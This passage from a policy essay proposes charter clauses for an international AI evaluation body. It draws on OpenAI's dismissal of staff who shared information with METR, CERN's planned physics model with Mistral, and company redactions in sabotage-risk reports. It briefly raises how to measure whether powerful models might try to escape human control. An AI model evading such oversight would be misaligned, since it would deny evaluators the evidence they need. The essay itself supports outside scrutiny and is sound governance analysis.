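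OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company with dangerous and valuable secrets needs such policies and can't let each employee decide what to share. But OpenAI did not disclose what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

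Both accounts could be partly true, for instance if Korbak broke a rule while trying to help METR. Either way, OpenAI investigated and decided the case itself. Even if the company was right, its remaining staff now have a reason to be cautious when evaluators ask them questions.

### CERN's agreement with Mistral

A joint laboratory can also become dependent on a company by building its work around the company's technology. On 15 October 2026, CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company. They want to build a "Large Physics Model" and train it on billions of simulated particle collisions. The model would replace part of the chain of specialized programs that physicists now use to identify the particles a detector has recorded. It could also help evaluate designs for future detectors.

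CERN did not announce who would own the physics models it is partnering with Mistral to build. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the partners wanted AI that could "serve the whole physics community and be shared". That could mean releasing the weights or having physicists send their data to Mistral's servers. An open release is plausible because Mistral describes itself as a developer of open-weight models, but neither side promised one in the announcement. They also disclosed no timeline or budget, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026).

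The announcement also does not specify who supplies the computing power or whether Mistral may use what it learns in commercial products. Under CERN's usual policy, each partner would own what it produced, and CERN would get a free, permanent license for its own science. This license would protect CERN if Mistral owned the model, but a license only to run the model might not be enough. CERN expects its upgraded collider to produce ten times as many collisions from around 2030. If Mistral alone could retrain the model for the new data, physicists would depend on the company to interpret their own experiment.

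The final contract should give CERN the weights, the training code and enough documentation to retrain the model on its own. CERN can probably insist on this, because it has the physics expertise and the model would have few customers outside physics. An AI laboratory that needed a company's best general-purpose model would be in a weaker bargaining position.

### Seven protective clauses

A charter could reduce companies' influence with these clauses, whose time limits are only suggestions:

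1. Member states pass laws that give the body access to all models above an agreed size, including unreleased ones, and to the internal data and staff it needs. The body chooses the questions. If a company refuses to cooperate, the body publishes the refusal and the member state can fine the company.
2. The body may publish its main conclusion, how certain it is and how far it relies on secret evidence. The company has 14 days to point out errors but cannot block the text.
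3. A company may ask for specific redactions and must give a reason for each. The body publishes a list of them and of any other important evidence it left out. An independent reviewer who has seen everything settles disputes within 30 days. Redactions end after a year unless the reviewer renews them, and they may never hide that a company broke a rule or misled the public.
4. The body has its own computers, pays a fixed price to use companies' models, and keeps copies of the tools its main work depends on.
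5. It may pay technical staff far more than international organizations usually do. The money comes from governments or from a compulsory levy on all large AI developers.
6. Staff may not own shares in AI companies. Anyone who discusses a job with a company must report it immediately and stop working on that company's case. After leaving, they wait a year, on full pay, before joining any AI company.
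7. Company employees may give the body relevant information through a secure channel, whatever their contracts say. If the company dismisses one of them within two years, it must prove to an independent tribunal that it had another reason.

### Testing the clauses

A legal right of access would have stopped Anthropic from dropping the check on its computing power. But an international body cannot force a company to do anything unless a national government helps. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, but no international body has subpoena power. If the United States did not join, the body would still need the consent of American companies, and it should at least publish its agreements with them so that readers know what each company could refuse or redact.

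METR's right to publish its main conclusion was not enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes and improve the methods.

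Outside review of redactions has some precedent. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that this kind of review can miss evidence that was left out. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A company could avoid review by omitting evidence instead of redacting it, so the redaction clause has to cover omissions too. When the body writes the report itself, as METR did in November, someone else has to review the redactions.

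The reviewer could often replace a secret with something less precise. If one change in training had cut computing costs by 40%, the public version could give the saving as 25% to 50% without describing the change. Readers could then judge how much such changes contributed to the acceleration.

Its own computers would help the body analyze data and test open-weight models. They would help less with closed models, which normally run on the company's servers. The fixed price is meant for closed models. If the body pays for access and has a legal right to it, that access is not a favor the company can threaten to withdraw.

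The rule on job talks would have taken one person off METR's Anthropic team, a serious loss for a group that small. A larger body could cope more easily. It could also afford the paid waiting period, whose main purpose is to stop evaluators from going easy on a company they hope to join. A body with 200 technical staff earning €300,000 each would have a payroll of €60 million a year. If 15% left every year and all of them took the full year's pay, the waiting period would add €9 million a year.

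At OpenAI, the employee protection would have let a tribunal examine what Korbak sent to METR. He would have won if he had used the secure channel and sent only relevant information. OpenAI could have won by proving that he had ignored the channel or shared unrelated secrets. The protection would probably not have covered Balesni's work with other companies, because those companies are competitors, not public evaluators.

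### The objection about trade secrets

AI companies have good reasons to resist some disclosure. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them would have hurt Anthropic and could have intensified a race that many people consider dangerous.

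A body that collected secrets from several companies would also be an attractive target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

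METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

The clauses address most of the companies' concerns, though not completely:

| Company's concern | What the clauses offer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A report helps competitors | Redaction of specific facts | Competitors may learn that a better method exists |
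| An evaluator joins a competitor | A paid year's wait | Some secrets stay valuable for longer |
| Employees reveal too much | A secure channel, for relevant information only | Employees may misjudge what is relevant |
| Competitors avoid assessment | The same access law for all large developers in member states | Companies elsewhere are exempt |

The clauses protect least against theft, and the right of access increases that risk by giving the body more secrets to guard. The body should request only what it needs to answer a particular question and use managed access for the most sensitive files, which keeps them on the company's premises. For example, to check how Anthropic divided its computing power, METR would have needed records of how much each project used, but not the training code or the model's weights.
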